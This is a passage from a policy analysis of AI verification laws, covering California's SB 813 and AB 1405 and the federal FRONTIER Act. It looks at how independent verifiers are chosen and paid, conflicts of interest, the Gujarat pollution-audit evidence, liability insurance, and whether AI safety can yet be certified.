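In the Assembly, McNerney moved the job of writing standards from private verifiers to the state. The June 2026 version created a seven-member commission that would publish two tiers of voluntary standards. A minimum compliance standard would test whether a system met California law, and an advanced safety standard would test whether it went substantially beyond the law and reflected the best emerging practice. Ordinary auditors could apply the first, while the second was for IVOs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), calls IVOs "super-auditors". Outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

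Ball had wanted a commission without broad power to write rules, and the June version was nearly the reverse. Some supporters liked giving the commission that power. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that a standing commission could keep standards current, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The group also liked that the commission would set standards and private organizations would apply them.

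The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field to write standards for all of them. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and face court review. If not, it feared, the commission's standards could work like regulations without those safeguards.

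The second complaint seems stronger. Members of such commissions rarely draft technical standards, and the bill already required this one to convene working groups. But a voluntary standard can become hard to ignore once judges and customers refer to it, which is a good reason to give the public a say before the state adopts it. Committee staff suggested that McNerney add staff or have the working groups draft individual standards, and that he tie their adoption to the Administrative Procedure Act.

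TechNet worried mainly about conflict between states. Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own versions of the idea, and a company might face several incompatible definitions of best practice. Fathom instead expected IVOs to create a national standard in practice while Congress did nothing, since states often recognize each other's professional licenses. That would depend on other states choosing to recognize California's verifiers, which SB 813 could not require. McNerney accepted amendments that told the commission to align its work with existing audit standards where practicable, and to let companies reuse audits they had already obtained for similar purposes.

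Encode, an AI policy group, supported the bill on condition that the Governor share his power to appoint members. The June text let him choose five of the seven. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly choose the member representing civil society and the Senate Rules Committee choose the member representing workers. The same amendments added the sentence about lawsuits that remains in the law. Staff attributed it to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholder. The committee approved the bill 11 to 2.

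In August, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They also said the state's Department of Technology feared competing recommendations, because SB 53 already assigns work on frontier AI to the department and the Office of Emergency Services. The version of 24 August dropped the commission and the tiers, and left the remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency. Assembly staff did not say why in their floor analyses. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

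### What the enacted law requires

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. An applicant must show that it is competent and must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Grounds for removal include misleading statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

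The law sets no date by which the agency must designate an IVO. The 2025 bill had required the Attorney General to approve at least one verifier, a requirement critics disliked for good reason. Under the enacted text, the agency could meet its deadline without having designated any IVOs.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The text of 24 August had ruled out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on that company. The final text rules out only operational and management dependence, and treats financial dependence as a conflict of interest for the IVO to manage. Separating the fee from the result removes the most obvious incentive to favor the company, but an IVO that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to please its client.

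Developers can build, release or operate an AI system in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. The law also no longer mentions certifying a system or withdrawing a certificate, so IVOs lack the power that defined MROs. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. An MRO would also have reported the combined results of its assessments and whether developers had made the repairs it prescribed. Under SB 813, a developer can keep a bad assessment private.

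This makes it harder to believe Fathom's prediction of a "race to the top", in which developers seek out strict verifiers to gain a market advantage. Customers would have to compare the assessments that developers chose to reveal, which would use different methods and carry no common certificate.

The law's definitions are also awkward. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts "covered" audits, which examine whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. Yet an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, described the intended difference more clearly, saying that auditors check a developer's internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to test the models themselves and "check the homework" of the developer.

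If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, as long as the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. A developer can show the jury the audit as a sign of care, and the jury can still find the developer careless. The plaintiff can presumably use the audit too, for instance if it identified the danger that later caused the injury. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said the law already allowed in 2025.

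The Business Software Alliance, a trade association and the only opponent on the official list by 30 August, objected that the law never defines an "identified" standard. The objection has some merit, because the law requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs but does not specify whether every standard it considers counts in a lawsuit. The Alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, since a jury might wonder why a careful developer did not get one. Such an expectation would put more pressure on developers than anything else in the law, but whether it develops depends on cases that nobody has yet brought.

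### The registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the Assembly committee that heard SB 813 in July. The enacted text requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An IVO that only assesses model risks, without auditing the controls that state law requires, would apparently not need to register.

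AB 1405 has firmer rules on independence than SB 813:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, or audit a company in which it has an interest likely to impair its judgment.
- A firm may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company and had a material part in the matter under audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version would have barred such jobs for a year afterward.

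Licensed accountants satisfy most of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The auditor gives its report to the company and must describe any gaps in the evidence or access it had. The public can report misconduct through the registry. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

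In the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of the program. If 50 auditors registered and had to cover the full estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which large accounting firms could afford more easily than a new nonprofit could.

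The case for both laws rests partly on earlier failures. Several California bills, including SB 53, originally required independent audits but lost the requirement before they passed. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed such a requirement, writing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had neither common standards nor rules for the auditors' conduct. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the state had to decide who may audit, and by what standards, before a mandate could succeed. When SB 813 proposed a way to do that, the Chamber and TechNet asked California to wait for national and international standards instead. Their position is consistent, but it would have left the state without qualified auditors until those standards were ready.

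OpenAI endorsed the two bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company would rather have Congress require independent technical assessments, but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step toward a system with more required audits, and that safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to measure against.

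## Mandatory verification and the question of who pays the verifier

Private verification began as a voluntary scheme. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* still describes a system in which AI companies "opt in" to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. In 2026, members of Congress proposed making verification mandatory for the largest developers, without the protection from lawsuits that was once meant to encourage them to join.

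Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included provisions on private verifiers, workforce training and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

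### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some reporting duties. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

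Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have followed it. Very large developers must also retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models the company uses only in-house. A company whose framework promises very little could pass the yearly audit and still fail the IVO's assessment.

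The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. If a model is expected to produce $300 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefits counts, and the developer will usually have the most optimistic one.

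An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. SB 813, by contrast, lets a developer keep a bad assessment private. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too.

The consequences of a bad finding depend on how urgent the danger is. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the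 federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on such grounds.

The IVO recommends repairs for a serious weakness that is not yet an imminent danger. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. But the bill sets no penalty for a developer that rejects the advice. The Under Secretary's regulations might require repairs in some circumstances. Otherwise, the pressure to make repairs comes from publicity and from the developer's knowledge that a plaintiff could show the report to a jury.

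The July text also reverses the bargain that Ball proposed in 2025 by protecting verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. Nobody can sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few verifiers would enter the market, because a small one could not survive a lawsuit over a disaster. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful.

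### Competing bills and state laws

H.R. 9925 was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own auditing, disclosure and incident-reporting requirements on developers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

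Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and still relies on IVOs, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

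The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the current federal bills, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and, like Trahan's bill, leave the testing to private verifiers.

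Government evaluators do not depend on the developer for their income. Very few companies need this kind of assessment, which weakens the usual objection that government cannot hire enough experts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier labs, public assessment "could be faster and more independent". Private verifiers would also draw on the same small pool of experts, so a better reason to prefer them is Ball's argument for trying several methods at once.

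In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for both binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued in its letter that companies cannot be trusted to set the rules for their own products. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that relies on private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today.

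Two states have enacted laws that use parts of the model. Connecticut's, enacted in spring 2026, keeps verification voluntary. It creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it, which is a weaker form of the bargain that California abandoned. Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer is complying with its own framework, much like the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act. Neither state requires a private verifier to decide whether a developer's precautions are sufficient.

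Developers may start hiring auditors before Congress acts. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### The developer as client

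A company that must hire a verifier can still look for an easy one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a "key design flaw" in every leading version of the IVO model. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The developer chooses its verifier and pays it.
2. A strict verifier costs the developer more than a lenient one, through delays, repairs and bad publicity.
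3. A verifier wants to keep its clients, so it loses income by being strict.
4. Nothing else that the verifier stands to lose outweighs that income.

The first premise is true of the FRONTIER Act. Very large developers "retain" an IVO of their choice, and the bill doesn't specify who sets the fee or how. It forbids payments that depend on results only for the yearly compliance auditor. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which makes it looser than SB 813 on this point.

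The second premise has exceptions, since a developer selling to banks or hospitals may want a certificate that its customers respect. The third is especially plausible here because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but an IVO with only one or two very large developers as clients might have to close if one left.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Fathom defends the FRONTIER Act by arguing that government can revoke a verifier's license when its work proves inadequate. The bill requires revocation if a model the IVO verified falls short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. These are real deterrents, but they matter less to a verifier that expects never to be found out.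 Under the bill's immunity, a verifier also risks only its license and future fees, however much damage follows.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where certain plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For another 233 plants, chosen at random, they assigned the auditors randomly and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

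Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants audited under those rules then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The same auditing firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than they did for plants that paid them directly, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the character of the firms.

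This supports the Institute for Law & AI's argument and suggests a simpler remedy than replacing verifiers altogether. The Commerce Department could collect fees from very large developers and assign an IVO to each. The FRONTIER Act already allows repeat assessments, as the Gujarat reform did, so it would need to add only the fee collection and assignment. However, the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can be sure how much each change contributed.

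The auditors in Gujarat measured chimney emissions, and their work was much easier to check than an AI verifier's would be. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. Two competent, honest teams might test the same AI model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. An AI verifier could therefore defend a lenient judgment more easily, and the government would have more trouble deciding which verifiers should lose their licenses.

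How government pays verifiers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model a regulatory market in which AI companies and private regulators copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the model, if regulators earn a bounty only for catching unsafe behavior, companies learn to behave safely when regulators are watching closely. The regulators then catch nobody and earn nothing, so they stop investing in better methods, and unsafe behavior becomes profitable again. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators even when they catch nobody, unless government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

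The FRONTIER Act's rule on licenses is fairly close to that recommendation, because a verifier keeps its fee after a clean report and loses its license for a failure it should have noticed. But the model contains no data from real AI verifiers, and the recommended scheme works only if government discovers enough of the failures. For catastrophic risks, the clearest proof that a verifier missed something may not come until the catastrophe happens.

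### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would examine a developer before setting its premium, and charge more for dangerous practices. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would pay the resulting claims from its own capital, which is a much more direct penalty than the possible loss of a license.

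The scheme needs strong liability law because an insurer pays only what its client owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance "likely will not work without liability". The complete defense in the first version of SB 813 would have left insurers of certified developers with little to lose.

Insurers have less incentive to prevent losses that far exceed the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society and $500,000 to the insurer. If the precaution cost $5 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

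Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base prices on. In another form of the race to the bottom, an insurer could win clients by undercharging for years and look successful until the first disaster bankrupted it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), whose author has an email address at an AI insurance company, nonetheless finds that insurance could reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI if government designs the requirement carefully. It suggests a specialized insurer or one that developers own jointly, and would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

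Catastrophe bonds could supply more capital. Investors would put money into a separate fund, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a license. The bonds would raise the limit on payouts, but no market could cover a loss that destroyed the economy in which the investors held their money. Insurance therefore gives the least protection against the worst risks that frameworks are supposed to address. It looks more useful for large but survivable harms, alongside a verifier whose fee does not come from the developer.

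### Can anyone certify safety yet?

Even an honest, well-paid verifier needs a way to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, but Ball began his plan by admitting that no formal measure of safety exists.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler, Ball and others, defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels require deeper access and more independent checking. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

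These levels are practical because they measure the rigor of an audit rather than the safety of a model. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it described, or that its security controls work, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs assess whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even with complete access to a developer's records, an auditor cannot learn the probability of a catastrophe from them if the developer doesn't know it.

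Supporters of private verification reply that demand for verifiers would help build the missing science. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing organizations improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. A guaranteed market would give researchers a reason to start such organizations, and regular access to frontier developers would let them study problems they cannot study from outside. This is plausible, but it depends on who pays the verifiers. Developers have reason to pay for tests they expect to pass, while a central fund or an insurer would have more reason to pay for tests that find problems.

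The July bill also makes little allowance for a science that is still developing. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An official who took those words literally might license no IVOs, and the duty to hire one, which begins a year after the first license, would then never take effect.
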